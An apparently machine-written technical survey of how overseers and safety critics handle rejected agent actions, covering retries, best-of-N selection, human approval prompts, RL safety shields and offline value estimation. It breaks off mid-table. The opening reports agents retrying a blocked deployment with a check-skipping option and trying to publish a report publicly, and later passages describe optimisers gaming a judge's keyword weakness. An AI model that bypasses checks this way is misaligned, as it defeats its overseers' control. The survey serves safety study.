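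Agents sometimes respond to a failed or blocked action by trying to get around the obstacle, and sometimes by taking a safer course. Anthropic reports that when a deployment command failed a check, an agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another example, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's guard blocked that attempt. In this case and two others, the agent then found a safer path or checked with the user.

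An optimiser can find a critic's weakness without a hint. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser used to raise the scores given by a language-model judge. The judge was sensitive to certain keywords, and the optimiser discovered this even though nothing in the history of earlier changes pointed to it, because imitating the wording was an easier way to score well than being precise. Tightening the judge's scoring instructions didn't help in four successive rounds of calibration against expert labels. The only gain came from making the judge write its rationale before its score.

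Scores can rise quickly with feedback. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a self-improving loop rewrote 105 test scenarios to raise their scores from a judge. The mean score, out of 5, rose from 1.86 to 3.37 after one revision, then to 3.69 and 3.88. The loop wrote test material and did not guard an agent, and it is unclear from the scores how much of the rise was real. But four independent attempts would have had roughly equal means, so the formula for independent attempts would be badly wrong for such a loop.

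Withholding the reason also has a drawback. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that vague feedback often stopped helping or lowered quality after a few turns, while specific feedback reliably moved the output in the intended direction. A sensible compromise is to describe the damage but leave out the score. Reading "This folder holds the only backups" helps the agent find a safer command, whereas from "risk 0.62, limit 0.60" it mainly learns how small a change would pass.

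### First accepted or highest-scored

An overseer that draws its own candidates can also stop at the first one that passes. For the same average number of draws, this is often the better method.

A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots a critic's true pass rate against its false pass rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that this curve and *p* completely determine the accuracy of both best-of-N and first-accepted selection on a given problem. If the curve is concave, meaning that each loosening of the threshold lets in a worse mix of actions than the one before, first-accepted selection is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws. Best-of-N has to choose from its N candidates even when all of them are bad, while first-accepted selection keeps drawing until one passes.

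The proof lets first-accepted selection draw for as long as necessary. In their experiments on two sets of maths problems, Dorner and colleagues stopped after 25 draws and counted an empty result as wrong. First-accepted selection still did better when the average number of draws was small, but best-of-N caught up as that number grew. An empty result does less harm to an overseer with a good fallback than to a system that must answer a maths question.

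With unlimited search, both methods approach the same accuracy,

*mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*)

where *m* is the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end, or how many times likelier a safe action is than an unsafe one to get the very highest scores. With *p* = 5% and *m* = 9, the limit is 32%. Raising *m* to 100 would raise it to 84%.

In the trap example, *m* is zero. If only the good commands count as right answers, the curve runs along the bottom for the first 0.1% of false passes, where the traps are, and then jumps to the top. The area under it, a common summary of a critic's accuracy, is still 99.9% of the maximum. With a passing score of 0.9, an overseer that runs the first accepted command runs a trap at most 1% of the time, however many attempts it makes. Best-of-100 runs one 9.5% of the time, and best-of-1,000 runs one 63% of the time. But if a cautious developer raised the passing score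 to 1.1, the overseer would accept only traps. Raising the passing score is another way of searching for high scores, and it should count towards the search budget.

We therefore can't predict much about a large search from the results of a small one. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever either method's accuracy up to a given budget, its accuracy could eventually be zero or perfect. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, more search can't make first-accepted selection less accurate, but its accuracy could still level off immediately or become perfect. On one grade-school maths question, best-of-N had almost the same accuracy with different verifiers for up to three candidates, but the accuracies diverged with more.

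Yano and colleagues use their formula for the point where wrong answers catch up to build a stopping rule that needs no labels. The rule fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the curve centered on higher scores as the right answers. The rule would fail with a critic that gives traps its highest scores, because it would count them as right answers.

Iyengar's results are more favourable to choosing the highest-scoring candidate. On real software-repair tasks with two or more candidates, this beat every fixed threshold Iyengar tried with the same critic. That comparison fixes the number of candidates, so it leaves out the benefit of stopping early with a threshold. On maths problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On the science questions, the highest combined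 score was right only 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call. In Iyengar's mathematical formulation, a threshold relies on the critic's average precision over everything it accepts, while choosing the highest score relies on the critic's precision at the very top, where an overseer's developer usually has much less data.

### When stopping does harm

A developer who distrusts the critic might block every rejected action and end the run. Anthropic's guard wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, but if these errors are independent, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. Ending the run after every block would make long tasks impractical.

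Iyengar found a similar loss on the software-repair tasks. When the agent had only one attempt, blocking every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the critic rejected correct patches. The best plan was to use no critic when the agent had one attempt, a lenient threshold when it had two, and a stricter one when it had four or more. An overseer shouldn't copy that plan unchanged, because the benchmark scores a wrong patch no lower than a missing one, while a wrong action on a production server can be far worse than no action.

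Stopping can also leave the system in a bad state. Suppose the agent frees space by moving the database to a larger disk. It shuts the database down, copies half the files, and then proposes a command that the critic rejects. Doing nothing keeps the service offline, and so does ending the process, which is what Anthropic's system does when no person is available. The developer needs a fallback that can undo or finish the current operation, much as control engineers prepare a backup policy in advance. The overseer should check that this fallback is available before the agent shuts the database down.

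### Asking a person

A person may have information the critic lacks, especially about what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its guard had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. The user could quickly say whether they had consented.

But people often approve requests without thinking. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers each did a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while the guard blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the gap is large enough that an ordinary permission prompt isn't a dependable fallback.

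*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same weakness outside the laboratory. Of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt to approve running `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

People approve fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gives them more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. In one unsafe request, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it built the file from invoice data that the user had said not to share. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact command lowered this to 43%, and adding the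 user's original instruction and a full log lowered it to 33%. Also stating the combined consequence of the agent's actions lowered it to 24%, although this last improvement is within the margin of error. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, and the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt. Twelve requests are too few to show how fatigue would affect these results.

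A reviewer's attention is limited, so asking more often can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with 125 agent actions that the author labelled by hand. Three language models, each playing a different character, reviewed the actions and agreed only moderately about which were risky (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Turan then assumes a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and gets steadily worse after that. Under this assumption, safety rises and then falls as the guard asks more often. It is highest when the guard sends 64% of actions to the reviewer, in which case 42% of the dangerous ones get through. When the guard sends every action, 57% do.

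The inverted U follows from the assumption of fatigue and was not observed. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, which supports the assumption, but even near the start they missed five out of every six dangerous commands, so fewer prompts alone would not have made them reliable.

Which questions reach the person also matters. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a guard trained to choose between running an action, asking about it and refusing it. The guard asks when an action is acceptable in principle but the user's intention or the target is unclear, and refuses actions that no intention would justify. A developer can adjust how readily it asks, but this setting never turns a refusal into permission. Most of the general-purpose models tested could avoid needless questions only by running many actions they should have asked about. One model asked needlessly in under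 4% of cases but ran more than 57% of the actions that needed a question.

An overseer can also ask about a whole plan before the work starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products that do this and let the user attach comments or changes. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections probably concern taste more than safety, but they suggest people read the plans.

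The table below matches each response to the situations where it works best.

| Response to a rejected proposal | Search against the critic | Fits when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a fallback | None | An unsafe action would be very costly, and the developer has checked that the fallback is safe from the current state | A half-finished task or a missed emergency |
| Ask a person | None | The doubt is about what the user wants, requests are rare, and the prompt states the consequences | Approval out of habit |
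| Return it to the agent, up to K times | Grows with K and with what the feedback reveals about the critic | Safe alternatives are common, and a mistake would be cheap or reversible | Retrying a hopeless step until the critic makes a mistake |
| Run the top-scored replacement | Grows with the number of candidates | Waiting is dangerous, no fixed response is safe, and tests with as many candidates show that the top scores are reliable | A rare action that the critic badly overrates |

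## Limiting how far a replacement may move from the proposed action

When an action is a set of numbers, such as a steering angle and a braking force, an overseer can change a rejected proposal only as much as safety requires. Engineers developed this approach for robots and vehicles, where a small change to an action usually has a small effect.

### The smallest change that meets a limit

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted a learning agent to run systems such as data-centre cooling without ever letting a temperature or pressure cross its limit. Their "safety layer" predicts the next value of such a signal as

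next value ≈ *c* + *g* · *a*

Here *c* is the current value, *a* is the action, and *g* lists how sensitive the signal is to each number in the action. A small neural network computes *g* from the current situation, so the sensitivities can differ between situations. Within one situation, the prediction changes linearly with the action.

If the proposal *p* would push the signal past its limit *L*, the layer looks for the closest action that meets the limit. The shortest route is directly against *g*, since any sideways movement adds distance without changing the signal. The replacement is therefore *p* − λ*g* for some positive λ. The layer stops as soon as the predicted signal reaches the limit, so *c* + *g* · *p* − λ|*g*|² = *L*, which gives

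λ = (*c* + *g* · *p* − *L*) / |*g*|²

If this comes out negative, the proposal already meets the limit and runs unchanged.

Suppose an agent assigns computing load to two racks of servers. The room is at 24 °C and the limit is 27 °C. Each unit of load heats the room by 3 degrees on the first rack and 4 on the second. The agent proposes loads of (1, 0.5), which would heat the room to 29 °C. The excess is 2 degrees and |*g*|² is 25, so λ is 0.08 and the layer subtracts (0.24, 0.32). The replacement, (0.76, 0.18), would heat the room to exactly 27 °C and lies 0.4 units from the proposal. Cutting the load on the second rack alone would have required a change of 0.5.

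The layer does very little search. It compares no candidates, and it stops at the limit even if the model predicts that going further would be safer. By contrast, in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) describe a filter that replaces a rejected action with the one that scores highest on a learned safety critic. They prove that this keeps a system safe if the critic is exactly right, but the guarantee does not hold if the critic has errors.

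Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues tested their layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball in a bounded space and two with a spaceship between walls. They first trained the linear model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the layer in place, the agent never broke a constraint in ten runs of each task. When they instead penalised the agent for going near the walls, it still broke constraints many times at every setting they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach its target.

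The model predicted more accurately when the agent repeated one random action throughout each training episode than when the agent drew a new one at every step, but the safety layer built on the model worked less well. A developer therefore shouldn't choose an overseer's critic by its prediction error alone.

### Where the smallest change fails

The replacement is exactly at the predicted limit, which leaves no room for error. If a unit of load on the second rack adds 5 degrees instead of 4, the room reaches 27.18 °C. A margin can absorb small errors like this one. In the ball tasks, for instance, the layer began correcting when the ball left the middle 80% of its range. But a straight-line approximation usually gets less accurate with distance, so the largest corrections tend to be the least reliable.

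The formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time, which is reasonable for a spaceship near one wall. Suppose urgent jobs on the racks need a total load of at least 0.96. The proposal meets this requirement, but the temperature correction reduces the total to 0.94. Loads of (0.84, 0.12) would satisfy both limits and are only slightly further from the proposal than the corrected loads, at a distance of 0.41. To find them, the overseer has to solve for both limits together. If the urgent jobs need a total load of 1.2, no pair of loads satisfies both limits, and the overseer needs a fallback.

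*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) requires the set of safe actions to be non-empty and convex when projecting a proposed action onto the nearest safe one. Convex means that any mixture of two safe actions is also safe. The safe actions of a car approaching an obstacle aren't convex, because the car can pass on the left or the right but not through the middle. A tiny change in the proposed action could then switch the replacement from one side to the other.

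Sometimes it is too late for any correction. Sue and colleagues give the example of a car that is travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb and will hit it whatever the driver does. A model that predicts only the next step may not detect such a situation early enough to avoid it.

Projection can also hide information from an agent that is still learning. Loads of (1, 0.5) and (1.24, 0.82) would heat the room to 29 °C and 31 °C, but the layer changes both to (0.76, 0.18). The agent gets the same reward for each, so the reward doesn't teach it to prefer the smaller error. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is to penalise the agent in proportion to the size of the correction.

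### An editor trained on a safety critic

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) replaced the formula with a second neural network. In their system, SEditor, one policy proposes an action for the task and an editor policy adds a change to it. Each number in an action lies between −1 and 1, and the editor can raise or lower each one by up to 2, so the editor can turn any proposal into any other action.

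Training pushes the editor to maximise

*w* · Q_safe(*a*) − max(0, Q_task(*p*) − Q_task(*a*))

Q_safe is a critic that gives higher scores to actions it predicts will lead to fewer violations. Q_task estimates future task reward. The subtracted term is the task value lost by running the edited action *a* instead of the proposal *p*. The weight *w* rises when violations exceed a target and falls when they are below it.

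The editor's search takes place during training, where many small adjustments push it towards actions with high safety scores. The loss of task value and the additive design, which makes a small edit the natural starting point, both restrain its edits, but neither sets a hard limit. An edit that loses no task value is not penalized, however far it moves the action, and if violations persist, *w* grows until the safety score dominates. Q_task is also only an estimate, so wherever it overrates the edited action, the loss of task value will appear smaller than it is.

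Yu, Xu and Zhang tested SEditor on 12 robot-navigation tasks and two car-racing tasks, with a target of at most one violation per 2,000 steps. On some navigation tasks, it had up to 200 times fewer violations than an unconstrained agent with similar success. It averaged 1.10 on a combined measure of safety and task performance, compared with 0.67 for the best competing method. Its violation rate still sometimes drifted above the target. The agent also had to learn from its own violations, so this kind of training can't be used where even one violation is unacceptable.

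They also tried penalising the distance between the two actions instead of the loss in task value. This made little difference in navigation, but racing performance fell sharply. One recorded race helps to explain the drop by showing that distance can be a poor guide to consequences, even when actions are numbers. At one point the editor changed a left turn into a right turn, a large edit with no predicted loss. Later, with the car at the edge of the track, a slight change in steering had a large predicted loss.

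### Limits on a policy and limits on an action

A *trust region* is a limit on how far a new action or policy may move from a trusted one. In reinforcement learning, the term usually refers to training. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm from 2015, updates a policy by solving

maximise E[A(*s*, *a*)] subject to E[KL(new policy, old policy)] ≤ δ

The advantage A(*s*, *a*) is how much better action *a* is in situation *s* than the old policy's average choice. The algorithm estimates it from the old policy's experience, so the estimate is most reliable for policies that behave like the old one. The limit δ applies to the KL divergence averaged over the situations the old policy encounters.

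Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, added limits on expected costs, such as the number of steps a robot spends in an unsafe area. They proved that after an update

expected cost ≤ cost limit + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and ε is the largest expected change in cost, in any situation, from letting the new policy choose one action. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the possible overshoot is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so here the bound guarantees nothing. In practice the method did much better, keeping simulated robots close to their cost limits throughout training. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same KL-limited update as its starting point.

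An average limit of this kind can't replace a limit on each correction. Suppose a critic rejects proposals in only one situation out of 1,000. An update that changes the policy only in that situation can have a KL divergence of 10 nats there and still average 0.01. Ten nats is enough to turn an action with a 1 in 22,000 chance into a certainty. A limit on each correction would apply in the rare situation too, but it wouldn't limit the total, since many small corrections in the same direction can still add up to a large change.

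### Switching to a backup policy

A fixed backup policy makes no attempt to stay close to the proposal, and the critic only decides when to switch to it.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) was an early, less restrictive version. It trained a critic to estimate the probability of a future violation if the proposed action is taken. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over. But the recovery policy is trained to minimise the same critic's estimate, so it can learn to exploit the critic's errors. The method had no formal guarantee, though its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than earlier methods' in simulation and about 3 times better on a physical robot.

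Some of its failures appear to come from this search. When a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling the others, a recovery policy trained directly on the critic's gradient did much worse than one that planned with a learned model of the arm's motion. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger, but the switch came too late or the recovery policy chose badly. The researchers suggest that a person could take over at such moments instead.

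*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed, conservative backup policy obtained from existing data or a simulator. Before each action, the system adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, assuming that the proposed action runs and the backup policy then takes over. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy takes over without running the proposal. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the expected further cost is 3. With no uncertainty in the estimate, the total would be 9 and the proposal would run. But if uncertainty adds 1.5, the total is 10.5 and the system switches to the backup policy.

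They prove that, with high probability, the expected total cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that:

- random disturbances follow a normal distribution;
- the system's behaviour, rewards and costs vary smoothly, within known bounds;
- the true behaviour always lies inside the model's error bars;
- the backup policy meets the budget under every model that fits the prior knowledge.

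Even then, a single episode can exceed the budget, because the guarantee concerns the expected cost. The practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, and nothing ensures that its error bars are wide enough. In five runs on a real remote-controlled race car, the agent still stayed within its budget throughout training and ended with about twice the backup policy's reward.

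*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger guarantee under a stronger assumption, that the filter is perfect. Such a filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest region where staying safe is always possible, and the replacement always keeps the system inside. If training starts in this region, the agent never fails, and it can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy.

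Their result holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes, because the agent can learn to propose a better one itself. Searching for an excellent replacement therefore has little long-term benefit when the agent trains with the filter. But a learned critic only approximates the boundary of the safe region, and an agent already working on a server may not be learning from its corrections.

### A correction that shrinks with uncertainty

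Another kind of shield makes small corrections and takes the critic's uncertainty into account. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) built it for a simulated four-legged robot. Five critics each estimate the probability that the robot will get through the next *H* steps without a failure such as a fall. In one step, this probability may drop by at most half of its margin above 0.5, for example from 0.9 to 0.7.

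Let *S* be the shortfall, or how far the proposal's predicted safety is below the required level, and let *g* be the gradient, which gives the direction in which predicted safety rises fastest. The shield may leave part of the shortfall uncorrected. This part is σξ, where σ is the standard deviation of the five estimates and ξ is a slack variable. The shield then minimises

|*a* − *p*|² + ρξ² subject to *g* · (*a* − *p*) + σξ ≥ *S*

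where ρ is the penalty on slack. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best correction is a multiple *k* of *g* and that the best slack is *k*σ/ρ. Putting both into the constraint gives *k*(|*g*|² + σ²/ρ) = *S*, so the replacement is

*a* = *p* + *g* · *S* / (|*g*|² + σ²/ρ)

With σ = 0, this is the 2018 formula with the sign reversed, because here the safety estimate has to stay above its limit instead of below it. The next table shows the effect of increasing σ for a shortfall of 0.4, a gradient of length 1 and a penalty of 1.

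| σ | Distance moved | Shortfall left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The less certain the critics are, the less the shield changes the action.

In simulation, the shielded robot coped better with noisy actions, sudden pushes and uneven ground than a standard agent or one with an existing type of learned shield. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to be too cautious. When the robot was pushed, the critic failed to flag 8% of unsafe episodes on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground, which was not in its training data.

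These results hardly test the rule of moving less under uncertainty, because the experiments used a penalty ρ of 1,000. The standard deviation of five probabilities can't be much above 0.5, so σ²/ρ is at most about 0.0003. This term affects the correction only where |*g*|² is similarly small, which means that changing the action barely affects the predicted safety. There it prevents the enormous correction that dividing by a number close to zero would otherwise produce.

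The shield also contains the opposite rule. It scores an action by averaging the most pessimistic 40% of the critics, or the lowest two of the five. Suppose the required level is 0.7 and the estimates are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. All five average 0.7, which would pass, but the lowest two average 0.45, which is 0.25 too low. Disagreement between the critics therefore makes this shield correct more, except where the gradient is tiny.

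### When to move less and when to demand more

An overseer could also raise the required level of safety by σ. In the table's example, with σ = 1, this would increase the shortfall from 0.4 to 1.4. Without slack, the action would move by 1.4, seven times as far as under the shield's formula. The better choice depends on what the overseer is uncertain about and which mistakes do harm.

If the overseer doubts that the proposed action is safe but knows what change would make it safer, it should require more of that change. For example, if a car may be too close to an obstacle, the overseer should make it brake harder.

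The overseer may instead be unsure what its correction will do. Suppose that moving the action by one unit raises safety by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. To minimize the average squared error around a target gain of 0.4, the overseer should move the action 0.4 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.32 units. This is the shield's formula, with the variance of the effect (0.25) in place of σ²/ρ. But it penalizes overcorrection as much as undercorrection. If only undercorrection does harm, the overseer should plan for the weaker effect and move 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 units. If the correction might reduce safety, no distance is reliably safe, and the overseer should use a fallback.

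Moving less is therefore sensible when the agent's proposals are usually sound, overcorrecting is about as harmful as undercorrecting, and the overseer can soon try again, as the robot's shield can 50 times a second. Requiring a higher score is right when the harm would be irreversible, as long as the overseer has a reliable way to tell which direction is safer or has a tested backup policy, as in the system of Wendl and colleagues. Without either, a higher requirement only makes the overseer search harder for a high score where the critic's estimates are most uncertain, unless the critic gives lower scores to unfamiliar actions.

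### Why distance works badly for tool calls

Text has no comparable measure of distance. Suppose an agent proposes a database command that deletes login sessions older than 30 days:

`DELETE FROM sessions WHERE age_days > 30`

Changing `>` to `<` in a command that deletes old sessions alters only one character, but the command then deletes the recent sessions instead. A twenty-line script could delete the same rows as the original command. Any limit on text distance that allowed the script would also allow the one-character reversal. The formulas for small corrections don't work here either, because there is nothing halfway between `>` and `<` and so no gradient to follow.

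Changes to numbers in a tool call, such as raising 30 days to 90 or capping a payment, are easier to limit because the developer can specify in advance which direction is safer. For other changes, the developer could limit consequences instead of wording, for example by letting a replacement affect only the files that the proposal would have affected.

Staying close to a proposed action helps only when that action is nearly right. This rule would fail on the disk-cleaning server, where the agent proposes to delete the backup folder. It would allow the scratch-disk command, which affects the same files but still loses the backups, and forbid emptying the package cache, which is harmless but affects different files.

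## Limiting the search to what the critic's data support

An overseer can run only replacements of a kind whose results are recorded in the critic's training data, instead of only those close to the agent's proposal. The *support* of the data is the range of situations and actions they cover. On the disk-cleaning server, emptying the package cache is inside the support if the logs contain many cases of it, while moving backups to the scratch disk is outside.

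Most of the research on limiting a search to what the data support comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns a policy from recorded actions and their results and can't try anything new. The program chooses actions by a learned estimate of their value, which also covers actions that nobody tried in the recorded situations. An overseer searching for a replacement does the same when it maximises a learned score over candidates whose results nobody has observed. Unlike the offline program, the overseer sees what happens after a replacement runs, but by then the backups may be gone.

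### How a wrong guess spreads to familiar actions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave the name *extrapolation error* to unrealistic value estimates for actions missing from the data. In reinforcement learning these errors don't stay where they start. The critic's score Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and training adjusts it with a rule called the Bellman backup:

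Q(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

The reward *r* and the next situation *s*′ come from the logs. The last term is the critic's own estimate for the best next action, discounted by γ, and the maximum includes actions that never appear in the logs.

Suppose the agent stops the database to move the files to a larger disk. In the logs, the next step was always to copy the files and verify the copy, which is worth 0.8. The logs contain no examples of moving the files without verifying them, so the critic's value of 1.5 for that is a guess. With γ = 0.9 and no reward until the end, the backup gives stopping the database a value of 1.35 instead of 0.72. The next backup gives the action before it 1.22 instead of 0.65. The critic now overestimates both actions by almost a factor of two, even though both may appear thousands of times in the logs.

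*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) bounds the growth of such errors. After each round of training, the error is at most the new error from that round plus the discount factor γ times the largest expected error from the round before. If every round adds an error of δ, the total can approach δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ when γ is 0.99.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an agent offline on three sets of data:

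- everything another agent had done in a million steps of learning, with a lot of random variation in its actions;
- the experience of an agent that was learning at the same time, with the same algorithm and from the same data;
- a million steps by a trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The second case is the most surprising because the two agents differed only in which of them was acting. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tried the action, got a poor result and corrected its estimate. The offline agent couldn't test its estimates this way. With the expert's data, it soon learned to prefer actions the expert hadn't taken, and its value estimates diverged.

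Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve this. On another simulated robot, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues found that the critic still predicted huge positive values for a policy whose real returns were negative, no matter how many expert samples they added.

A critic trained on labelled examples to predict only the immediate harm of one action needs no backups, so its errors can't compound through them. It can still mispredict the harm of an unfamiliar command.

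### Restricting which actions can compete

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to imitate the logged actions. In each situation, BCQ draws *n* actions from this model, lets another network shift each one by at most Φ, and takes the one with the highest Q-value. Together, *n* and Φ set how much the system can search. With *n* = 1 and Φ = 0, it imitates the logs. As *n* grows and Φ expands to the full range of actions, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, including its extrapolation error.

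BCQ was the only method in their tests that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. In one task, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time. Imitation did poorly, but BCQ did much better than the noisy demonstrations. A year later, however, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy, the offline methods of the time failed to outperform that policy.

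A policy can also stay too close to the logged behavior. Suppose operators emptied the package cache in 90% of past cases and compressed old logs in the other 10%, but compressing logs is better. A policy whose probabilities must resemble the operators' will keep emptying the cache most of the time. BEAR, the method Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets the new policy take any action at any frequency if the logged policy took it with probability at least ε, so the new policy could compress logs every time. Lowering ε admits more good actions, but also more actions with little data behind them.

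Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler restraint. Their method, TD3+BC, trains a policy to maximise

λ · Q(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)²

where π(*s*) is the policy's action and *a* is the logged one. If the action is a single number and Q rises with slope *g*, the best choice is *a* + λ*g*/2. The policy therefore moves further from the logs wherever the critic's score rises more steeply, including where the steepness is an error. This is a pull towards the data with no hard limit, much like the editor in SEditor.

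Fujimoto and Gu also found that the performance of policies from every offline method they tested varied widely from one episode to the next, even at the end of training, while that of policies trained by trial and error did not. A policy that does well on average can therefore still have very bad episodes, and Fujimoto and Gu question whether offline methods are ready for safety-critical uses.

### Changing the scores instead

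Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lets every action compete but lowers the scores of those missing from the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic to minimise

α · [ log Σ exp Q(*s*, *a*) − average Q over logged actions ] + ½ · (Q(*s*, *a*) − target)²

The log-sum-exp term is a soft maximum over all possible actions, so minimising it pushes down the highest scores. The average is subtracted, so minimising the whole expression pushes up the scores of logged actions. The squared term is the usual training objective, which pulls each logged action's score towards its Bellman target. The weight α sets how strong the caution is.

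The net downward push on an action's score is α times the amount by which its share of exp Q exceeds its share of the logs. Suppose the critic scores emptying the cache at 0.6, compressing logs at 0.8 and the scratch-disk command at 1.2, and the first two make up 70% and 30% of the logs. Their shares of exp Q are 25%, 30% and 45%. Training pushes the score for emptying the cache up by 0.45α, leaves the score for compressing logs almost unchanged, and pushes the score for the scratch-disk command down by 0.45α. The squared term doesn't act directly on the scratch-disk command, which has no recorded outcome. The score of a harmless command missing from the logs would fall in the same way.

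Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the critic doesn't overestimate the average value of the policy's actions. The proof covers lookup tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. Individual logged actions can still have inflated scores, which is a problem for an overseer because a search over many candidates favors those actions. A stricter version of the objective, without the upward push, guarantees a lower bound on every action's value, but in one test its values were 151 points too low, compared with 43 for the standard version.

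*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never queries the critic about unseen actions during training. IQL replaces the maximum in the Bellman backup with an *expectile* of the logged actions' values. This is an average that gives weight τ to values above it and 1 − τ to values below it, so higher values count more when τ is above 0.5. If 90% of logged actions have a value of 0.6 and 10% have a value of 1, then τ = 0.5 gives the ordinary mean, 0.64. Raising τ to 0.9 gives 0.8, and 0.99 gives 0.97, close to the value of the best logged action. A trap that scores 1.2 can't affect the result unless it is in the logs. IQL then trains its policy to imitate logged actions, with more weight on the better ones.

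This protection applies only during training. An overseer that used the trained IQL critic to rank two hundred new commands would rely on exactly the estimates that IQL avoids during training.

Other methods learn a model of what each action does and penalise uncertainty in that model. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty λ*u*(*s*, *a*) from the reward at each step, where *u* is an estimate of the model's error. If *u* bounds the error, the resulting policy does about as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. *MOReL* (2020) ends the simulation with a large penalty once the uncertainty in the model's prediction for an action exceeds a threshold.

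All these methods are several years old and now serve mainly as baselines and building blocks. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still teaches TD3+BC because it shows the trade-off between score and familiarity in one line. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train real robots. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines conservative scoring with backups that span several recorded steps, and reports consistently better results on a standard benchmark than the older single-step methods.

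### Subtracting the uncertainty

An overseer can apply the same idea by choosing the action with the highest *lower confidence bound*, μ − κσ, rather than the one with the highest predicted value, μ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimate, and κ sets the degree of *pessimism*. The next table gives this bound for three commands.

| Command | μ | σ | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
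| Empty the package cache | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Compress old logs | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
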